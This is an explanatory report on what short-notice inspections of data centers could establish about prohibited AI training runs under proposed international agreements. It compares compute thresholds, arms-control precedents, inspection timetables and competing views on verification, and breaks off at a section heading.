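# What a short-notice inspection of a data center could establish about a suspected training run

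## Training runs, data centers and the questions inspectors would ask

In a short-notice inspection of a data center, outside inspectors visit within hours or days of asking. They want to know whether the computers inside are carrying out an AI training run that an agreement bans, or that the operator should have declared but did not. The idea comes from arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request an inspection of any site on another member's territory to settle a suspicion, and researchers have written a similar right into draft agreements on AI.

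No government has signed such an agreement, though interest in one grew during 2026. In the summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials, which would be a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into a data center. Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

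Inspectors would go to the data center because chips are the part of AI development they can find and count. Data, code and finished models are files, which people can copy in secret. Examining a finished model also establishes little, since even its developers struggle to verify many of its properties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes this point and recommends looking at computing power instead, because large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical hardware and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

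### What a training run does

An AI model is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A training run is the computation that sets or changes the weights. It usually starts from random values and repeats one cycle:

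1. The cluster (the linked machines working on the run) reads a batch of data and divides it among groups of chips, each group holding a copy of the model.
2. Each group runs its share through the model and measures the error, for instance how little probability the model gave to the word that really came next.
3. Working backwards through the arithmetic, the chips compute a gradient. For each weight, this is the rate at which the error would grow if that weight increased.
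4. The groups exchange their gradients over the network and average them.
5. Every weight moves a small step against its gradient. In the simplest version the new weight is w − ηg, where w is the old weight, g the averaged gradient and η the size of the step.

A large run repeats this cycle on new batches many thousands of times over weeks or months. Usually, no group of chips can start on a new batch until all the groups have finished exchanging gradients, so thousands of chips work and wait more or less in unison, and they need very fast links between them.

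Chips fail often at this scale, so the training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers it needs to resume from the same point instead of starting over. For an inspector, a checkpoint is the most direct physical trace of a run.

Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training comes first and teaches the model general patterns from a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running a model to produce outputs, such as answers to a customer's questions, without changing its weights. Training and inference overlap, because during reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time running inference to generate the attempts.

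The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI also estimates that the size of the largest runs grows about fivefold a year.

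### From the grid connection to the chip

An inspector who followed the electricity into an AI data center would begin at the substation, where high-voltage power arrives from the grid. Some sites also have their own power plant. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. After the substation come transformers, which lower the voltage, and switchgear, which routes the current and cuts it off when there is a fault. Batteries carry the load through a brief interruption, and diesel generators take over in a longer one. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists all of these among the standard electrical parts. Plans for one of the sites that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 emergency generators.

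Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, so the cooling plant is about as conspicuous as the power supply. Liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit, which carries it to chillers outside the building. Some chillers release the heat by evaporating water in cooling towers, and others blow air over refrigerant coils. Epoch AI notes that rows of this equipment are visible in satellite images.

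The racks inside are steel cabinets a little over two meters tall. One common NVIDIA rack holds 72 accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, and its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a whole rack in an ordinary data center. The accelerators sit in servers along with general-purpose processors and memory. Very fast links connect the accelerators within a rack, a second network of switches and fiber connects the racks to one another, and slower links connect them to storage and outside networks. Storage holds the training data, the checkpoints and many of the site's records.

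Cluster software runs on a few management machines and assigns accelerators to programs. It also keeps a job log, a record of which program ran on which machines and when.

Who controls these parts varies from site to site. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the computing hardware and OpenAI uses it. An inspector might therefore need electricity records from one firm, job logs from another and an explanation of the work from a third. Inspectors would also have to decide where the site ends. In its database of AI data centers, Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them.

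Data centers vary widely in size. The usual unit for comparing them is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 accelerator, or about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and its computing equipment alone can draw 1,246 megawatts. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The strictest proposals would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost around $500,000 in 2025.

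### Who would ask for a visit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft agreement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Under Article X, any member state may request a challenge inspection when it has credible information about dangerous AI activity. A council, at first just the United States and China, then decides whether the inspection goes ahead.

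A state might also want an inspection for its own reasons, for example if its intelligence service suspects a secret training run in another country. Scher and colleagues expect treaty members to respond to a confirmed violation with diplomacy and sanctions first, and then, if the danger warrants it, with other means of disrupting the project. A government considering that last step would want to know beforehand whether its suspicion is right. A treaty body has to reach a finding it can defend to other members, while the government has to judge how likely the violation is and what follows if it guesses wrong.

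### What counts as a prohibited run

Governments would like to ban dangerous models, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so drafters use the amount of computation instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the compute threshold a proxy, chosen because the science of AI safety is too immature to support a better rule.

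The MIRI draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not prompting. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval and may use only techniques on an approved list, so even a fairly small run can be a violation if nobody declared it. The drafters deliberately set the main limit below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. They wanted a margin because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three a year.

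Other drafters have set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Four left the threshold open. The four that set one, all from 2025, were the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

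| Proposal | Ban on runs above | License or monitoring for runs above | Ban on speeds above | License or monitoring for speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

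The bans on training runs set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. In proportion, 10,000 of them would need a little over a day, and a site the size of Colossus 2 about 11 minutes. The same site would need about eight days to reach 10^27 FLOP. No real run would scale so perfectly, but under the lowest limit a very large site could start a run and break the limit between the request for a visit and the inspectors' arrival. Under the highest limit, the inspectors might well arrive while the run was still in progress.

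The speed limits cap the rate of computation, so a site's past activity doesn't affect whether it can exceed them. At 16-bit precision, 10^19 FLOP/s is about 10,000 H100-equivalents and 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000. A site with fewer H100-equivalents than a limit requires cannot exceed that limit by itself.

Some proposals don't use a FLOP limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would have companies disclose how they divide their computing power, have auditors check the disclosures, and cap the share going to research on more capable models, using 15% as an example. An inspector enforcing that cap would have to establish what a computation was for, which is much harder than establishing its size. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that inference would also need monitoring if someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, since merely running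 the model could cause the harm.

Existing law gives inspectors little help in verifying a training run. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report runs above 10^26. Both relied on the developer's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to check whether reported compute is accurate or whether developers have disclosed all the runs they should.

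### Four questions in one

To find out whether a data center is hosting a prohibited training run, inspectors would ask how much training the site could do, what it is running now, what it has run before, and whether the work is being done somewhere else.

To work out the site's maximum computing capacity, inspectors would count the accelerators, identify their type, look at how the network connects them, and check the total against the power supply and cooling. If that maximum is too low for a prohibited run in any plausible length of time, the site cannot have done one alone, and its logs matter much less.

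To learn what the machines are currently doing, inspectors need live evidence: network traffic, changes in power draw and the programs in memory. On suitably equipped chips, they could also ask for attestation, a signed record generated by the hardware that identifies the chip and the software it is running. This evidence covers only the hours of the visit. If the operator had stopped a run the night before, inspectors would find the machines idle or serving customers.

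Past work matters most when a rule limits total FLOP, because the total builds up over weeks and the illegal part may have ended long before the inspection. The evidence of past work includes job logs, checkpoints, electricity bills and what staff remember. The operator holds most of this evidence, and some of it is easy to delete.

Inspectors can hardly determine from inside the building whether the work is going on elsewhere. To find out, they would want chip sales records, satellite images, informants, and information about where the site's outside connections lead. Koopmanschap and Barten treat hidden capacity as a separate problem, and expect enforcement to fail there first as the computation needed for a dangerous model shrinks.

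*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the task into checking that declared uses of chips are what the operator says they are, that known data centers have no undeclared uses, and that there are no hidden data centers. This scheme suits a standing regime, in which operators report as they go and monitors keep a continuous record. Inspectors who arrive on short notice may have no such record, so they have to establish separately what the machines are doing now and what they did before.

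## Three views of what a visit can prove

Researchers disagree about how much of this a visit could settle. On the access view, the most optimistic of the three, inspectors could settle most of it with existing methods if they were allowed to go anywhere, read everything and question anyone. On the monitoring view, inspectors could count the hardware but could not certify what it had been doing unless someone had installed monitoring equipment beforehand. On the residual-doubt view, even a good inspection leaves so much uncertainty that what governments do next will depend on how they handle it, since hosts will guard their secrets and the training may be happening in another building.

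### The access view

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, make the boldest case for relying on people. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could walk through the data centers, examine hardware and question staff. They would also get read-only access to company messages, code, work logs and telemetry (running measurements of what the chips are doing). An inspector would see about as much as the company's own head of information security.

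The proposal depends on how much AI companies already record. According to Choussat and Khoja, most of them capture employees' screens and keystrokes, and they constantly save logs of experiments and jobs to keep track of their computing power. The company could give inspectors a login to its existing systems, so they would not have to build their own. They would start with the jobs using the most computing power and ask what each was for. AI agents could read the rest and flag anything odd for a person to check. Choussat and Khoja compare hiding a prohibited run to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. The run would have to go unnoticed in the logs and telemetry, and by the staff and the inspectors in the room.

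They also think inspectors could enforce rules about purpose, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, or limits on post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Inspectors who read the code and talk to the engineers could often learn why someone is running a program, which a chip count or a power meter can't show.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also argues, more generally, that access can make up for immature technology. Much verification research aims to check a computation without seeing it, to protect the host's secrets. Inspectors need far less of that research if the host lets them read the code running on its chips. Scher and Thiergart also rate counting the chips and checking their identifiers as highly feasible within a year.

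They are less confident than Choussat and Khoja, though. They assume an opponent that may spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they say it is difficult to verify that a known data center is not doing a large training run. They warn that inspectors might struggle to confirm that the code they read was the code on the chips. Most of the mechanisms they review need years of research. Their work gives good reason to think that access helps a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that access is enough.

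*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an earlier paper by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), falls between the access view and the monitoring view. It reviews ten methods and concludes that inspectors with sufficient access to data centers, chip factories and AI developers would add "a great deal of robustness". At a data center, inspectors would check chip identifiers, total computing power, records of large training runs and signs of tampering. But a note to one of the paper's diagrams says the chips would probably have to keep activity logs for data center inspections to detect unauthorized training runs. That logging would have to be arranged long before the visit.

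Whole-lab inspection is also a standing arrangement. Inspectors who had spent months in a company would know its people, projects and normal workload, and they would be there when a run began. A team that arrives on two days' notice might get the same login but would lack that background, and the host would have had two days to prepare. The access view therefore holds for a short-notice visit only if the records from before the inspectors' arrival have not been deleted or falsified.

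### The monitoring view

A hall of 10,000 accelerators looks much the same whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap" from locating a data center to determining its use. They identify six largely independent sets of methods for doing so, and hope each could eventually verify compliance without the others. Three need equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

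Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress on it. The methods that rely on people need little preparation and could give some assurance now, but nobody knows how much. Their reliability is harder to estimate than the equipment's because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

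*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates six kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and whether they could after five years of serious effort. For rules on the computations inside data centers, the ratings are "No" now and "Yes" after five years. Under one scheme that would make verification possible, states would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centers and set up a separate data center, which both sides had checked and trusted, to examine sensitive work without revealing it.

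That "No" comes from a deliberately pessimistic analysis. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread a training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computing power needed, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. One large commercial site with a cooperative owner would be an easier case. Scher also co-wrote the report, so the access view and the monitoring view differ partly because the two works assume different levels of cooperation.

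David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, reports in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the equipment was still not ready in December 2026. More people are working on it, however. Perrigo (2026) profiled a small group of engineers for TIME magazine in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure. The Center for AI Safety, which employs Choussat and Khoja, was one of the two hosts, so it is also supporting the technical route.

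Arms control offers another argument for putting monitoring first. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors who worked for an international institution used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom treaty members sent to check on one another. The paper recommends that an AI treaty with many members also rely mainly on remote monitoring. A new organization would continuously track power-grid data, chip exports, patterns in cloud use, and telemetry that companies volunteered, with on-site inspection as a backstop.

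Those figures describe past treaties and aren't evidence that monitoring would catch a hidden training run. The proposed division of labor still makes sense for a visit, because inspectors who arrive after a site's electricity use doesn't match its declared work need to explain only that discrepancy rather than reconstruct the site's whole history.

### The residual-doubt view

The skeptics whom Choussat and Khoja set out to answer come closest to holding this view. The essay doesn't name them, but says that some belong to groups that favor a slowdown. The skeptics reason that states will refuse any verification that gives away their secrets, and that the methods meant to protect secrets cannot yet withstand a hostile government, which might fake workloads or extract the secret keys that chips use to sign statements. They conclude that the United States could never be sure that China had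 slowed down, and would have to keep racing. On this argument, an inspection fails if it leaves the other side unsure, even if nobody has cheated.

A stronger version of the argument draws on researchers who are more hopeful. Harack and colleagues write that states believe the openness needed to show compliance makes them less secure. Scher and Thiergart write that in some of the futures where verification matters, AI code and model designs would be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. A government would be least willing to open the sites where it does its most secret work, and inspectors would probably want to see those most. If so, hosts will rarely open those sites to the kind of inspection the access view describes.

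Choussat and Khoja reply that inspectors would learn little that a rival state can't already steal. Staff change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on the company Slack, and spies and hackers can get much of the rest. This argument is fairly convincing for today's commercial labs but weaker for a government project on a military site. Even a company with poor security might not want to hand a rival everything at once, since stealing it would take time and might fail.

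A different problem is that the work may be happening elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that a careful violator will choose the route least likely to lead to discovery. The overall chance of catching that violator is therefore roughly the lowest chance of detection on any route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors would catch 95% of prohibited runs at known sites, while all other methods together would catch 30% of runs at hidden ones. The violator would hide the run, and the chance of detection would be 30%. Better inspections could raise the 95% to 99% without changing that result.

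Baker and colleagues note that the rule is a simplification. A hidden site may cost so much that the violator takes the riskier route anyway, and small violations on several routes can add up to a large one. Choussat and Khoja also doubt that anyone could hide enough chips. Governments could compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites.

Politics can add to the doubt. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not used their right to a challenge inspection when a great power backed the suspected violator. They would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. They also think AI will be harder to judge than chemical weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it comes close to proving a violation, but the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. Under a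 rule about dangerous capabilities, inspectors would have to make a judgment, which the host could dispute more easily than a finding that a run exceeded a plain FLOP limit.

The main weakness of the residual-doubt view is that governments don't need certainty. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might accept 90% confidence. They say it could respond to an ambiguous finding by asking for clarification, investigating a narrower question, demanding more intrusive checks, asking the host to pause the cluster, or imposing partial penalties. Each response gives the host a chance to clear itself but takes time, so the residual-doubt view is most persuasive when a violator could finish a dangerous model within days or weeks, or when a government is considering an attack it can't undo.

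### What all three accept

People on all sides can accept that inspectors who get into a data center can count and identify its chips with current methods. They can also accept that the count alone won't show what the chips were doing, and that inspectors should combine several methods because each has gaps.

A data center shutdown is also much easier to verify. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new verification tools would be needed later, to let the data centers restart. Scher and Thiergart likewise think outsiders could confirm a shutdown from a site's power draw and knowledge of its backup generators. The three views therefore differ mainly over sites that keep running, where inspectors have to check the host's claim that the work is harmless.

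Without an AI treaty to learn from, the arguments rest on precedents from other weapons and on how the machines work.

### Where they part

The disagreement comes down to six questions.

1. How soon do inspectors get in, and how much may they see? The access view requires the machines, the logs and the staff, before the host has had time to rearrange them. A host that can delay for a week or close off the important rooms removes most of its advantage.

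2. Does a site's capacity reveal its use? For sites too large to rule out by size alone, the answer depends on whether power draw and network traffic can tell training from other work when the operator is trying to disguise it.

3. Can inspectors trust the records? Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to defeat a data center inspection. The access view is much stronger if a false log would conflict with evidence the operator can't change, such as the electricity company's meter readings.

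4. What monitoring is ready? If equipment that can withstand a state arrives well within the five years that Harack and colleagues allow, a visit could draw on a record that began before the suspicion did. If states keep finding ways around it, inspectors will still depend on people and paper.

5. How fast can the evidence disappear? What matters is the comparison with the first question. A run that takes a week to wind down and clear away would still leave traces for inspectors who arrive in two days, while one that takes an hour might not.

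6. What lies outside the site? If governments can account for nearly all the world's AI chips, a clean result at one data center says a good deal about the country's compliance. With many chips missing, it mostly says that the run, if there is one, is somewhere else.

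## How soon inspectors get in and what they may see

Two arms control regimes already give international inspectors a right to visit a suspicious site at short notice. Under one, inspectors can get inside within a day, and sometimes within hours, but under the other they may have to wait outside for most of a week.

### Notice periods in nuclear and chemical inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has the quicker right of access. A state that signs an Additional Protocol with the agency accepts "complementary access", meaning visits beyond routine inspections. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), inspectors can use these visits to make sure that a site holds no undeclared nuclear material,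 or to resolve inconsistencies in a state's reports. They usually have to give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough if they are already at the site for a routine inspection or a check of its design. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that the 24-hour rule covers any location the agency names, including places the state never declared.

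The two-hour rule works because the inspectors are already on site. An AI inspectorate that regularly visited large data centers could ask to see another hall the same morning, but one that had never been to the site would first have to get a team there.

Challenge inspections for chemical weapons take longer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accusing state names the site, the suspected violation and the information behind its suspicion. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry. If the host gets only that minimum notice and then uses every hour the rules allow, an inspection of an undeclared site runs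 like this:

| Hours after the host learns the location | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors arrive at the point of entry |
| 24 | The host has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the perimeter and watch the exits themselves |
| 120 | Inspectors get inside |

The inspection can then last up to 84 hours. Most of the wait before entry comes from the 72 hours allowed for negotiating the perimeter, after which the host's proposed perimeter becomes final. A declared chemical plant must admit inspectors much sooner, within 39 hours on the same assumptions. If an AI treaty copied these rules, the operator of an undeclared data center would have the most time before inspectors entered.

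While chemical inspectors wait to enter a site, the rules let them take air, soil and effluent samples from the perimeter. Inspectors waiting outside a data center could detect heat from the machines, but that would reveal little about what the machines were computing.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considered the case for a challenge inspection after a chemical attack killed about 43 people in Douma. No state had ever requested one, so nobody knows how well the convention's inspection timetable would hold up against a host determined to use the delay. Russia protected Syria, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states tend to hold back when a great power backs the suspect. The rules also require the requesting state to put its name to the accusation and share at least some of its intelligence, and it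 will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

### The timetable in the MIRI draft

*Article X* of the MIRI draft is much faster on paper. Member states or the treaty agency's own analysts can prompt a challenge inspection, which a majority of the Executive Council must approve. The host then has 24 hours to grant access, during which the agency or any member state may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles as they leave. The inspectors come from lists kept in advance, and both the host and the accuser must approve them. No member has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

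The vote could be a serious obstacle because Scher and colleagues would start the council with just two members, the United States and China. A majority would require both, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. A treaty between two rivals would need a similar rule, or one that keeps the suspected state from voting.

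The council's vote could also give the host days more warning than the 24 hours in the text, unless the members had agreed not to tell the host about a request until the vote. The 24 hours start when the agency calls the inspection, but a host with a seat on the council would hear of the suspicion when the council began to discuss it. The council may also ask the host for more information before it decides.

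Someone also has to monitor the exits during those 24 hours. The chemical rules leave this to the host at first, and they exempt people and private cars leaving the site from search. *Article X* allows checks on both, but it doesn't explain how foreign officials would reach a remote site in time to carry them out, so the agency would probably need staff stationed in the countries with the most computing power.

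Under the same article, members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other national means of surveillance, and not to hide activity from them. Both promises would help inspectors who needed a site watched before they could reach it.

### Securing a building that data can leave by cable

To enforce the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Checking vehicles at the gate suited missiles, which have to leave that way, but it would miss a model's weights sent out over an optical fiber.

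To secure a data center, inspectors would first need a complete list of its outside connections. Large sites usually have several fiber routes, and some also have radio or satellite links. Inspectors could start with the operator's network plans and compare them with the records of the telecom companies that own the lines.

Inspectors would next measure how much data leaves on each connection. Encryption would hide the contents but not the volume. A site answering customers' questions sends out a steady stream of fairly small replies, so a sudden bulk transfer might stand out. Inspectors could also ask the host to limit the outgoing rate. Cutting the connections would be more secure, but it would cut off the customers. The rules for chemical weapons inspections forbid exit monitoring that unreasonably hampers a facility's normal work. An AI treaty would have to specify how much disruption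 a host must accept.

Someone with the right password could delete a job log from another city, so watching the outgoing traffic wouldn't protect the evidence that stays on site. On receiving notice, the host would have to suspend deletions, restrict remote access to the management machines and copy the logs and power records to sealed storage. Portable drives fit in a pocket, so checks on people would matter more than at a chemical plant.

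Preserving evidence would have to start within minutes of the notice, because logs can be erased long before a team can fly in. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the host country keep the first records of vehicles leaving the site. A suspected operator could likewise record its data center's network traffic, but that record would be only as trustworthy as the operator. Sealed traffic counters installed before any suspicion arose would be better.

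### What the host could cover up

Inside the building, both sides would need rules for managed access, which lets a host shield its secrets if it gives inspectors another way to answer their question. Under the chemical treaty, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of banned substances, and limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report must also describe how much access they got.

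Inspectors lose little when a computer in a chemical plant is covered, because it is usually incidental to the inspection, but in a data center the computers are what they came to see. A host that used the chemical rules to the full could log off every screen and cover every rack, and the inspectors could confirm only that the building contained racks. An AI treaty would need its own list, and one that followed the same reasoning might divide things up as follows.

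| Part of the site | What the host could cover | What inspectors would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Server halls | Customers' names, details of custom hardware | A view of every rack, and the identifiers of chips in racks they choose |
| Network | The contents of traffic | Which racks the fast links connect, and how much data leaves the site |
| Job log | Project names, details of small jobs | The machines, start time and end time of every large job |
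| Storage | The values of the weights, training data, customers' files | The size and date of any file large enough to be a checkpoint |
| Offices | Papers and screens unrelated to the cluster | Interviews with the people who run it |

If the host covered the items in the right-hand column, inspectors could only tour the site or, at best, count chips. The items in the middle column are most of what a company would fear losing to a competitor. The bargain therefore looks feasible for a rule about the size of a training run. It works less well for a rule about purpose, such as a ban on automated AI research, because inspectors would need to see the project names and probably the code.

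Letting inspectors choose racks at random could reduce what they see without weakening the inspection much, but only if the run occupies enough of the site's racks. If a fraction f of identical racks is working on a prohibited run, inspectors who examine n racks at random will miss it with a probability of about (1 − f)^n. If the run occupies a tenth of the racks, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But a run on 10,000 H100-equivalents at a site the size of Colossus 2 would occupy less than 1% of the racks, and the same sample would include one only about 18% of the time. That run could pass the strictest proposed limit in little more than a day. The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognize the run when they see a rack working on it, and that the host can't move the run before they reach the rack.

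Domestic law could narrow access further. The chemical treaty lets a host take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, and an AI treaty signed by the United States would probably need a similar clause. At a site like Abilene, where one firm owns the campus, another owns the machines and a third uses them, each might have its own objections.

### The access that reassures also exposes

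Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for why states so rarely agree to arrangements like these. The inspecting state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the same access can also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If the least access that would satisfy the inspecting state is more than the host could safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer one.

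In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to AI. He imagines a deal under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for managed access when something looked wrong. Daley worries that solving one verification problem can make another worse, because more access reveals more secrets and protecting those secrets leaves more doubt. Politicians who oppose the deal can then cite that doubt to demand more access.

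Daley begins with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were valuable because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use them to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed partly over this gap and partly over inspection procedures and treaty language. Later that year the two sides signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required intrusive inspections.

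Negotiators would probably fight over the MIRI draft's 20 visits a year in the same way. They might also reach a similar compromise, in which governments agree to inspections of commercial data centers but exclude military ones, where access would do them the most harm and a secret run might be most likely.

Neutral inspectors would ease the problem, since a rival learns less if its own officials stay outside. The chemical treaty bars citizens of both the accusing state and the host from the team. But it lets the accuser send an observer, so the separation isn't complete. The team must keep the observer informed, and the observer can stay in touch with the accuser's embassy. *Article X* doesn't exclude inspectors by nationality and relies on both sides' approval.

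Past treaties suggest that two rivals would be reluctant to let outsiders do the inspecting. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined the same Uppsala data as Andersson Sundén and colleagues. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 verification mechanisms. In agreements with more members, they did so under 53%, and international bodies handled the rest. But international bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms that allowed challenges, compared with 21% of mechanisms overall. This is a small sample, and it counts treaty provisions rather than visits that took place, but it suggests that drafters wanted a neutral party when one state would be accusing another.

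Neutral inspectors also have to understand what they see. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that paid usual inspector salaries would struggle to hire people who could question a cluster's operators on equal terms, and could lose good inspectors to the companies they had inspected.

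Inspectors can also reduce exposure by asking narrower questions. Chemical inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods, collect only facts that bear on the suspicion and discard anything irrelevant. Data center inspectors could ask whether any job used more than a certain number of chips for more than a certain number of hours. The answer would reveal very little about how the company trains its models. But inspectors would miss violations that the question didn't cover, such as a large run divided into jobs that each fell below the limit.

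Automated screening could cover more records. A program running inside the host's building could read the complete job log, add up related jobs and report to inspectors only whether the total exceeded the threshold. The chemical rules limit sample analysis in a similar way, with the instrument reporting only banned substances. Daley cautions that better AI analysis also makes it easier to infer secrets from harmless-looking records, so the host would need control over everything the program sent out. The inspectors would need proof that the program was genuine and was reading the real log. Experts on both sides would have to examine and approve the program long before a visit, since 24 hours would hardly be enough.

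These measures can bring the two quantities closer together for a simple limit on computation, but probably not for a secret military project, whose existence may be what the host most wants to hide.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

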